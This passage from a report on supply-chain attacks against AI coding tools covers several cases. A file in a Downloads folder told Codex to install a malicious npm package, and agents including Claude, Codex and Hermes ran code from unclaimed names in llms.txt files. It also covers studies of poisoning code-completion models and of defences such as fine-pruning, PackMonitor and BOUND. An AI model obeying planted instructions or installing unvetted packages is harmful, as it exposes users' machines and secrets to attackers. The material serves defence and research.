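The bait's subject, cryptocurrency, fits the idea that narrow topics favour the attacker, since an agent looking for a very specific function will find few legitimate packages that offer it. But the attackers had a more obvious reason to choose cryptocurrency, since people who write software for it often have some on their machines.

An attacker can also give an agent orders instead of recommending a package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that a file found on a company's computer contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious npm package.

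### Honest documentation with unclaimed names

In August 2026, researchers reported a related problem in documentation that no attacker had altered. Many websites have an llms.txt file, which summarises the site for AI tools and lists its important pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files. Software companies often include installation commands in theirs.

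Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes a press report that the researchers scanned 6,214 web domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms and found 8,265 such files. On 120 sites, the files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* names the researchers' company as Pandex and gives slightly different totals, with 237 bad references in 8,565 files. Some of the names were misspelled, and others belonged to packages that had moved, had disappeared or did not exist yet.

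The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when run. The first contact came after four minutes, one came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, which is stronger evidence than a download count. These programs included Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

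Pandex also tested agents by asking them to build a project with a vendor's software and documentation, without mentioning the llms.txt file. According to Tom's Hardware, two GPT-5 models ran the researchers' package at least 90 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort did so 30 percent of the time.

At least one attacker had already used such a name. Clerk, a company that provides login systems, told agents in its documentation to run a command with `npx`. Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) reports that no npm package of that name existed until an unknown person registered it and uploaded malware. Clerk has since corrected its file. It said the command was safe if the agent had already installed the right program through Clerk's plugin, but could otherwise have installed the malware. The reports do not say whether anyone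 was infected.

Here the company itself publishes the advice, and the attacker only has to claim the name it gives. This resembles slopsquatting, except that the name comes from a document, so every agent that reads the document gets the same name, whatever its model learned in training. Many accurate documents about the product offer little protection if the agent goes straight to the vendor's page and the mistake is there.

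### Whether rare topics are easier

A planted page is likely to work better for an obscure library because it competes with fewer legitimate pages in the search results and the model has learned less that could contradict it. The first advantage depends on how the attacker's page ranks.

Suppose a search tool shows k documents, and h honest pages and one planted page are all relevant to the question. If the tool ranked them at random, the chance that the planted page appears would be:

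P(shown) = k / (h + 1), or 1 if there are no more than k pages in total

If a search returns ten pages and the planted page is as likely to be among them as any honest page, its chance of appearing is 48 percent against 20 honest pages and 0.5 percent against 2,000. Targeting a rarely used library would then help the attacker a great deal. But if the planted page matches the question better than any honest page, the search returns it however many honest pages there are. The experiment by Gadey and colleagues was close to this case, since the tool found every planted function.

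A planted page about an obscure library has few competitors, but they may be hard to outrank. Such a library often has a distinctive name and one official manual, which should rank very high in searches for that name. A popular library has many more pages written about it, but many of them are old forum answers and copied tutorials that a planted page could outrank.

Ye and colleagues write that numpy may be harder to attack because it appears so often in training data, but their malicious name for numpy was a misspelling, and misspellings generally worked poorly. A fairer but still rough test compares seaborn, a less common library for statistical charts, with matplotlib and with pandas, because the malicious names in each pair had the same ending. Across the six target models, the more popular library was the easier target in eight of the 12 comparisons.

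These results show no advantage to targeting rare libraries, but they don't rule one out. The rates for seaborn come from only about 15 questions. More importantly, the team planted more documents for the more popular libraries. Planted documents made up 0.21 percent of the collection for pandas and 0.15 percent for matplotlib, but only 0.03 percent for seaborn. An attacker with a fixed number of pages couldn't plant more of them for more popular libraries. Nobody has tested whether the 3 percent threshold for matplotlib holds for every library, but if it does, an attacker would need about 60 planted pages for a library with 2,000 documents and only one for a library with 20.

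The evidence on the second reason, what the model learned in training, is also indirect. Ye and colleagues expect models to rely more on retrieved documents for subjects that their training data covers less, but they did not measure this. In the cloud-function tests, wrong documentation misled GPT-4o even about common functions, so training on a subject may offer only limited protection.

Researchers could test both reasons without training a model. They could plant one page about a library and keep it fixed while increasing the number of honest pages from five to 5,000. They would do this for a library that is common in the model's training data and for an invented one. If honest pages protect users mainly by crowding the planted page out of the results, the attack should weaken for both libraries as honest pages are added. If the model's exposure to a library in training matters, the attack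 should work less well on the common library even when the planted page is among the results.

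## Defences, and where rarity weakens them

To stop bad suggestions, model developers can clean the training data, repair the trained model or restrict the names it suggests, and users can control what they install. Most of these defences compare code or a package with something already known to be good, but for an obscure library there is often little to compare against.

### Searching the training data

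Planted examples are easy to find if the defender knows what insecure code to look for and the attacker has not hidden it. Semgrep, a tool that searches code for dangerous patterns, has a rule for the unsafe template call that was a target completion in the CodeGen trials. When Aghakhani and colleagues applied the rule, it caught every file planted in the plain attack. But each dangerous function needs its own rule, and few people will write one for a library with a dozen users. Attackers can also disguise insecure code so that scanners miss it.

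A defender who doesn't know the target completion could look for suspicious repositories instead. The 800 planted files in the first experiment on code completion contained about 180,000 lines, and only 1.5 percent of repositories are that large. But Schuster and colleagues point out that repositories above that size supplied about 42 percent of their training code. Excluding them all would do far more harm than the attack did.

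Two other methods examine a poisoned model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes from each file before predicting the next token. Planted files may share a pattern in their activations even if their text looks ordinary.

Activation clustering takes the activations from the model's last layer, reduces them to ten numbers per input and sorts the inputs into two groups. The defender treats one group as poisoned. The method works if the sorting separates the poisoned examples from the clean code.

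The spectral signature method finds the direction in which the activations vary most. It scores each input by how far its activations lie along that direction and discards inputs that score above a threshold. This works if the planted examples cause that variation.

Schuster and colleagues tested both methods under conditions generous to the defender, who had examples from the attacker's own files. The next table shows the share of honest inputs each method wrongly flagged, then the share of planted inputs it found.

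| Model and insecure option | Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | General | 81.0% / 86.0% | 83.2% / 80.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | General | 45.0% / 75.0% | 48.8% / 43.0% |
| GPT-2, ECB | Targeted | 41.2% / 92.3% | 89.8% / 82.7% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | Targeted | 42.9% / 73.0% | 57.2% / 57.0% |
| Pythia, ECB | General | 87.5% / 100.0% | 54.8% / 39.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | General | 33.6% / 100.0% | 20.5% / 98.0% |
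| Pythia, ECB | Targeted | 54.9% / 100.0% | 50.1% / 42.3% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | Targeted | 44.5% / 99.7% | 17.8% / 100.0% |

Activation clustering wrongly flagged between 33.6 and 87.5 percent of the clean inputs, and spectral signatures between 17.8 and 89.8 percent. In six of the eight tests, spectral signatures flagged clean code at a higher rate than poisoned code. Deleting everything flagged in those six tests would have increased the share of poisoned code in the data.

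Even the method with the best result in the table would discard many clean files in practice. If a corpus of a million files contained 800 planted ones, a method that found all 800 and wrongly flagged 17.8 percent of the rest would discard about 178,000 clean files. Fewer than one in 200 of the discarded files would be planted.

These detectors probably have particular trouble with rare libraries, although nobody tested this. A method that looks for unusual activations can't distinguish poisoned files from files that are unusual for other reasons. Clean code for a weather instrument or an old file format may differ from the rest of the corpus more than a planted example does, since the planted examples in these experiments were ordinary files with a line or two changed. Where a library or API pattern has few examples, the planted ones may even outnumber the clean ones, so that the clean ones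 are the outliers.

A defence's mistakes also do more harm where there are few clean examples. Suppose a context has 40 clean examples and 100 planted ones, and the spectral method performs as it did in the general SSLv3 attack on GPT-2. About 20 clean examples and 57 planted ones remain. The ratio of planted to clean examples rises from 2.5 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1, and the model loses half of the examples that show how to use the library correctly. A popular library would still have thousands of clean examples after the same filtering.

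Schuster and colleagues also mention defences that prevent rare features of the training data from influencing the model. For a niche library, this would be almost the same as having no training data, because nearly everything a model can learn about the library is a rare feature. Two-thirds of the packages in the survey of Python scripts appeared in ten scripts or fewer, so a filter that discarded patterns at that level would protect the model from some planted examples but leave it without examples of how most packages work.

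A company worried about a targeted attack can search a training corpus for features that should occur only in its own code, such as the names of its internal modules. Schuster and colleagues expect this to work because such features often identify a project uniquely. But the company needs access to the corpus, which most developers keep private. A general measure of code similarity did not work, because it matched an average of 42 lines between a target's files and the attacker's files, and 46 lines between the target's files and a random selection of the same size.

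### Repairing a trained model

If planted examples have already influenced a model, its developer can try to remove the effect without training a new one. In fine-pruning, the developer runs the model on a small set of trusted code and removes the network's least active units, on the assumption that some of them serve only the attack. The developer then trains the model further on the trusted code to restore its general ability and overwrite what remains of the attack.

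Schuster and colleagues removed 80 percent of the units in the model's last layer. The next table shows how this affected the general data-poisoning attacks. Each cell in the middle columns gives the values for the clean, poisoned and repaired models.

| Model and insecure option | Top suggestion | Average probability | General accuracy, poisoned → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 0.0% → 100.0% → 0.0% | 7.8% → 88.2% → 0.2% | 92.6% → 90.5% |
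| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 2.2% → 90.5% → 0.1% | 21.4% → 60.9% → 1.3% | 92.6% → 90.3% |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0% → 0.0% → 0.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% → 4.9% | 88.6% → 81.6% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0.0% → 39.5% → 7.3% | 0.0% → 36.9% → 9.3% | 88.6% → 81.6% |

The repair worked on GPT-2. Afterwards, ECB was never the top suggestion, and its average probability was lower than in a clean model. It still appeared among the top five suggestions in 93.6 percent of the files, but the clean model listed it there in every file, so this is not a remnant of the attack.

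The defence reduced general accuracy by about two percentage points in GPT-2 and seven in Pythia, whereas data poisoning itself had barely reduced it. Schuster and colleagues consider the defence's accuracy loss significant for a completion tool, and a developer who doesn't know whether a model is poisoned would have to accept it as a precaution.

Fine-pruning was much less successful on CodeGen. Aghakhani and colleagues tried it only in the path-traversal trial, using 10,000 clean Python files and removing 4 percent of the units in one part of each layer. After ten passes over the clean files, attack@10 for the plain attack had fallen from 80 to 55 percent. (The starting rate is from the final version of the paper; the first version reported a lower one.) Removing 8 percent of the units gave similar results. The share of general programming test tasks the model could solve in 50 attempts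 fell slightly, by 1.25 percentage points to 13.2 percent.

Even that improvement may have little to do with pruning. When the team simply continued the original fine-tuning for ten passes, with the planted files still in the data, attack@10 for the plain attack dropped to 45 percent. They found this surprising and did not establish the cause. It's hard to say how much the pruning contributed without a control model that was given the same extra training on clean files but not pruned.

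The trusted data may also have contained too few relevant files. If the secure Flask function was as rare there as in the first part of the team's collection, only three or four of the 10,000 files contained it, even though Flask is one of the best-known Python libraries. That is a small correction for a model that had trained on 140 insecure examples.

A random set of trusted files would probably contain no examples of an obscure library. If 20 files in a million use the library, there is about an 82 percent chance that 10,000 randomly chosen files include none of them. A developer would need 250,000 files to expect five examples, and would then have to establish that all those files are clean. Pruning could even do harm, because units needed for the library would look inactive on data that doesn't include it.

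A developer could instead choose the trusted examples library by library, perhaps from official documentation. Five examples for each of the 18,466 PyPI packages in the survey of scripts would come to about 92,000 files, which is feasible. But five examples cover only a few of a package's functions, and the survey found only a small fraction of PyPI's packages. Attackers would also target such a set. When Aghakhani and colleagues slipped ten planted files into the 10,000 trusted ones, the plain attack's success rate was still 80 percent after three passes of fine-pruning. With a clean trusted set, it fell to 70 percent. The difference is only four of 40 prompts and may be chance, but fine-pruning depends on somebody having checked the trusted data.

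### Allowing only registered names

Package names are easier to check than code because a registry can supply a complete list of them. Once the model has written an installation command such as `pip install`, *PackMonitor* uses such a list to block every token that could not lead to a name on it.

Suppose the list of allowed package names contained only `tabula-py` and `tabulate`, two real Python packages. After the model writes `tabula`, it can continue only with `-py` or `te`, because the system sets the probability of every other token to zero, including any that would end the name there. Once the name is complete, the model can write freely again. The real list had 706,618 names from PyPI.

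The study tested five open models from 2023 and 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters. The system prevented them from writing unlisted names in monitored commands, so the share of invented names fell to zero in every test. Answers took 7 to 28 percent longer, adding at most about 0.6 seconds. Performance on a standard set of programming tasks did not change, as expected, because the system is inactive while the model writes ordinary code.

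The guarantee covers only part of the problem. *PackMonitor* checked chat answers that contain `pip install`. It did not test complete coding agents, other registries or files that list a project's dependencies, though the method should in principle work for them. A model can still write an `import` statement for a module that doesn't exist, and the programmer may then guess the package name.

If a model doesn't know the right package and its first choice is not on the list, the restriction pushes it towards the next most probable registered name, which may belong to an unrelated package. The study measured whether the names existed and how many packages the models recommended, but not whether the packages suited the task. Such errors are probably more common for specialised requests, where the model has seen the correct name only a few times.

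The restriction also offers no protection once an attacker has registered an invented name and the list includes it. A list from last year excludes names that attackers have registered since then, but it also excludes every legitimate package published in that time. Updating the list more often adds both kinds of package sooner.

### Steering the model towards real names

Other methods make invented names less likely without ruling them out. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared seven methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. It tested them on eight open models with one to eight billion parameters, in four programming languages.

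Five of the methods change how the model chooses tokens. The simplest, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one. In nudging, another model from the same family supplies a token whenever the main model is uncertain. Three others contrast the predictions of two models, or of different layers in one model, to try to bring out factual knowledge. The remaining two methods are self-refinement, in which the model criticises and revises its own list up to five times, and retrieval, which adds descriptions of registered packages to the prompt.

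The next table shows the average share of invented names, counting each model equally. (The 24.7 percent given earlier for Python pools all the package names, so models that recommend more packages count for more.)

| Method | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% |
| Nudging | 18.9% | 18.5% | 33.0% | 35.7% |
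| Self-refinement | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

Retrieval was by far the best method for three of the languages but the worst in the table for JavaScript, where it raised the rate for seven of the eight models. The researchers suspect a problem with the collection of npm packages or with how their system searched it. A team that adopted retrieval because of the Python results could therefore make its JavaScript suggestions worse without noticing.

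The effect of nudging varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Nudging reduced the rate of invented JavaScript names from 40.4 to 12.3 percent for one small Qwen model, but raised it from 10.2 to 32.0 percent for the larger of two DeepSeek models. It also damaged some code, and 29 percent of that DeepSeek model's Rust programs contained syntax errors. DoLa, one of the contrasting methods, raised the overall average from 29.7 to 38.0 percent.

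A method can also lower the rate of invented names by making the model's recommendations less useful. The study therefore compared each recommendation with a set of packages whose descriptions resembled the description behind the request. Among the methods for which the study reports both measures, greedy decoding best balanced few invented names against useful recommendations. But even when the set contained ten suitable packages, the models named on average only 2.7 percent of them. They apparently draw on a narrow range of familiar packages, and a defence that favours the most probable name does not widen that range.

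All the requests came from descriptions of the 1,000 most popular packages in each registry. PyPI alone has more than 700,000 packages, so the comparison provides almost no evidence of how the methods perform when the right package is obscure. Retrieval might help more with obscure packages, because the model's own knowledge of them is poor, but only if their descriptions are good enough for the search to find them.

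The study also tried requests that told the model to use a package that doesn't exist. Retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest rate of invented names in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language, since the other methods only reweigh tokens and never check whether a package is real. But in Ruby, between 55 and 87 percent of the names were still invented under the best method for each model. The researchers attribute this to Ruby's smaller collection of packages, which gives models less evidence about what does not exist. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the models resisted false names best in Rust, which had the highest average rate of invented names under ordinary requests. The researchers credit Rust's strict naming conventions for this resistance.

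### Editing the model itself

Liu and colleagues instead make a small permanent change to the model. Their method, BOUND, first finds the five components of the network that most affect whether the model prefers an invented package name to a real one. It then adds a few parameters to those components and trains them on 50 requests. The training makes the real packages from the model's earlier answers more probable and the invented ones less probable, while a further term in the training objective discourages changes to the model's other predictions.

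In tests on three open models with about seven or eight billion parameters, BOUND reduced the average share of invented names from 44.2 to 15.3 percent on requests it had not trained on. The tests used requests for which more than half of a model's answers had contained an invented name. The effect was weaker when the task differed from the training. The share fell from 33.4 to 22.0 percent in installation commands, and only from 26.2 to 22.8 percent in complete programs.

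Several older editing methods achieved low rates by making the model stop recommending packages. One of them, ROME, reduced the share of Llama 3.1's answers on the training requests that contained a real package from 81.5 to 1.1 percent. BOUND mostly avoided this, although Qwen3's share on new requests fell from 79.9 to 74.3 percent.

This check is too lenient to show how BOUND affects recommendations of obscure packages. An answer passes if it names at least one package that exists, even if the package doesn't fit the task, so a model that avoided every unfamiliar name and always recommended numpy would get a perfect score. The requests again came from descriptions of popular packages, so it is unclear whether BOUND teaches a model to recognise invented names or partly to distrust rare ones.

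The table below compares the main approaches. The starting rates differ because the studies used different requests, so results are best compared within each row.

| Defence | Models | Invented share of package names | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction to a list (*PackMonitor*) | 5 models, 7–8 billion parameters | 3.3–8.4% → 0% | Answers take 7–28% longer |
| Retrieval | 8 models, 1–8 billion | 29.7% → 18.1% | More invented names in JavaScript |
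| Greedy decoding | The same 8 models | 29.7% → 25.6% | Little variety between answers |
| Model editing (BOUND) | 3 models, about 7–8 billion | 44.2% → 15.3% | Programming test changes by −1.4 to +0.6 points |
| Fine-tuning on valid packages | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16.1% → 2.7% | Programming test falls from 72.6% to 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on valid packages | CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% → 10.3% | Programming test falls from 18.3% to 4.3% |

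The fine-tuning results that *PackMonitor* includes for comparison show why a defence shouldn't be judged by its hallucination rate alone. Restricting the model to a list is the only approach here that reduces that rate to zero, and it needs no training. If a tool can control the model's choice of tokens, there is little reason not to apply this restriction to installation commands. Users of commercial models usually can't control token choice, but they can check the finished command against the registry before running it.

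### When the package exists

A registered package name can still be the wrong one. The Python library tabula-py extracts tables from PDF files, and programs import it as `tabula`. A model may therefore write `pip install tabula`. PyPI has an unrelated package with that name, which does not read PDF files. The installation succeeds, but the program fails when it calls a function that the package lacks.

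*PackMonitor* would allow this command, and a check for invented names would also pass it. In this case the mistake wastes a few minutes. If an attacker owned the shorter name, the same command could run the attacker's code. A careful attacker would also supply the missing function so that the program seemed to work.

PyPI and npm do little to stop attackers from publishing malicious packages under unclaimed names. Both reject some new names that are too similar to existing ones, and PyPI can quarantine a suspicious project, which blocks installation while administrators investigate. Since the beginning of 2024, PyPI has also required two-factor authentication of everyone who manages a project. This makes existing packages harder to hijack, but an attacker can still open an account and register a new name.

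Both registries also support provenance records, npm since 2023 and PyPI since 2024. A provenance record is a signed statement of which source repository and automated build produced a package. A user who already knows the right repository can use the record to spot a package built from a different one. The record does not show that the code is safe, since an attacker can publish malware from a public repository with a valid record. Many legitimate packages have no record, so a missing one is weak evidence of an attack, especially for a small library whose last release predates the system.

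A company can go further and let its machines install only packages from an approved list. This blocks invented package names, even those an attacker has registered, because nobody has approved them. However, someone must review every new package. Reviewing obscure libraries is the least rewarding, since each one serves few projects and the reviewer has little evidence from other users. If reviews take too long, programmers will look for ways around the list.

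A waiting period takes less effort. The installation tool ignores any version less than, say, seven days old, which gives people time to find malware in it. The `before` setting in npm and the `exclude-newer` setting in uv, a Python installation tool, can enforce a cutoff date. In the test with unclaimed names from llms.txt files, installations began within minutes, and a seven-day wait would have stopped the earliest ones.

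A company's delay before installing newly released packages helps only if somebody examines them in the meantime, which is less likely for packages that hardly anyone installs. An attacker who registers an invented name can also wait until the delay has passed. A fixed delay holds back urgent security updates too, unless the company makes exceptions.

The remaining option is to limit what a bad package can do. A programmer can install it in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords and can reach only the registry. Malware that runs during installation then has no passwords to steal and no way to send data out. This would have stopped the PhantomRaven packages from fetching their harmful code, which came from an outside address. Users can also keep some code from running during installation. The npm option `--ignore-scripts` skips a package's installation scripts, and pip's `--only-binary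 :all:` blocks packages that pip would have to build from source.

Isolation works equally well for common and rare packages because nobody has to judge the package first. It is probably the most important of these controls for coding agents, which may install a package before a person has read the command. But it protects only the isolated machine. If the program later runs somewhere with real data, the package's code runs there too, so someone still has to find out what the package is.

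### Checking an unfamiliar package

Suppose an assistant suggests the following program for reading tables from a PDF file:

```python
# Installed beforehand with: pip install tabula
import tabula

tables = tabula.read_pdf("report.pdf", pages="all")
```

The programmer has never used the library, and the install command looks plausible because the package name matches the import. The check should therefore start from evidence that the model did not supply.

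1. Search for the module together with the function, here `tabula` and `read_pdf`, before installing anything. This leads to the documentation of tabula-py, which gives the installation command as `pip install tabula-py`.
2. Open the PyPI page for `tabula-py` and follow its link to the source repository. Then check that the repository's own instructions name the same package. The second half matters because anyone can put a link to a well-known repository on a package page.
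3. Look at the release history, the maintainers and the other packages that this one requires. A long history is reassuring but not proof, while a package that appeared last week under a name the model suggested deserves suspicion. If there is a provenance record, it should point to the repository from the previous step.
4. Install a specific version in an isolated environment and run the program on a harmless PDF file. If it works, record the version and the file's cryptographic hash, so that later installations fetch exactly the same file.

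The first step already reveals the mistake. Asking the assistant whether `tabula` is the right package would be a weaker check, because the same gap in its knowledge may lead it to repeat its answer. For an obscure library, the search may find only one project page and no independent mention. The programmer then has to read the code, keep the package isolated or do without it.

### Checking an unfamiliar call

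The second example uses ldap3, a genuine Python library for querying the directories in which companies keep their user accounts. An assistant suggests these lines for an encrypted connection:

```python
tls = Tls(validate=ssl.CERT_NONE)
server = Server("ldap.example.com", use_ssl=True, tls=tls)
```

The program runs, and the connection is encrypted. The `validate` option is the one to question because it controls how the program decides whether to trust the other computer. According to Python's `ssl` documentation, `CERT_NONE` means the program does not check the server's certificate. An attacker between the two computers could therefore pose as the directory server and collect the passwords users send to it.

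Deleting the option looks like a natural repair, but in ldap3 `CERT_NONE` is also the default. The programmer has to ask for the check explicitly:

```python
tls = Tls(validate=ssl.CERT_REQUIRED)
```

Somebody who knows only the popular requests library could easily miss when a less common library doesn't check certificates by default, since requests checks them unless the programmer turns the check off. A model may make the same mistake. The documentation for the installed version is therefore a better guide than habits from similar libraries.

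The programmer can confirm the repair without relying on the model or on other people's examples by trying to connect to a test server whose certificate the machine does not trust. The original program accepts the connection, and the corrected one should refuse it. Connecting to the real server is not enough, because both versions would succeed.
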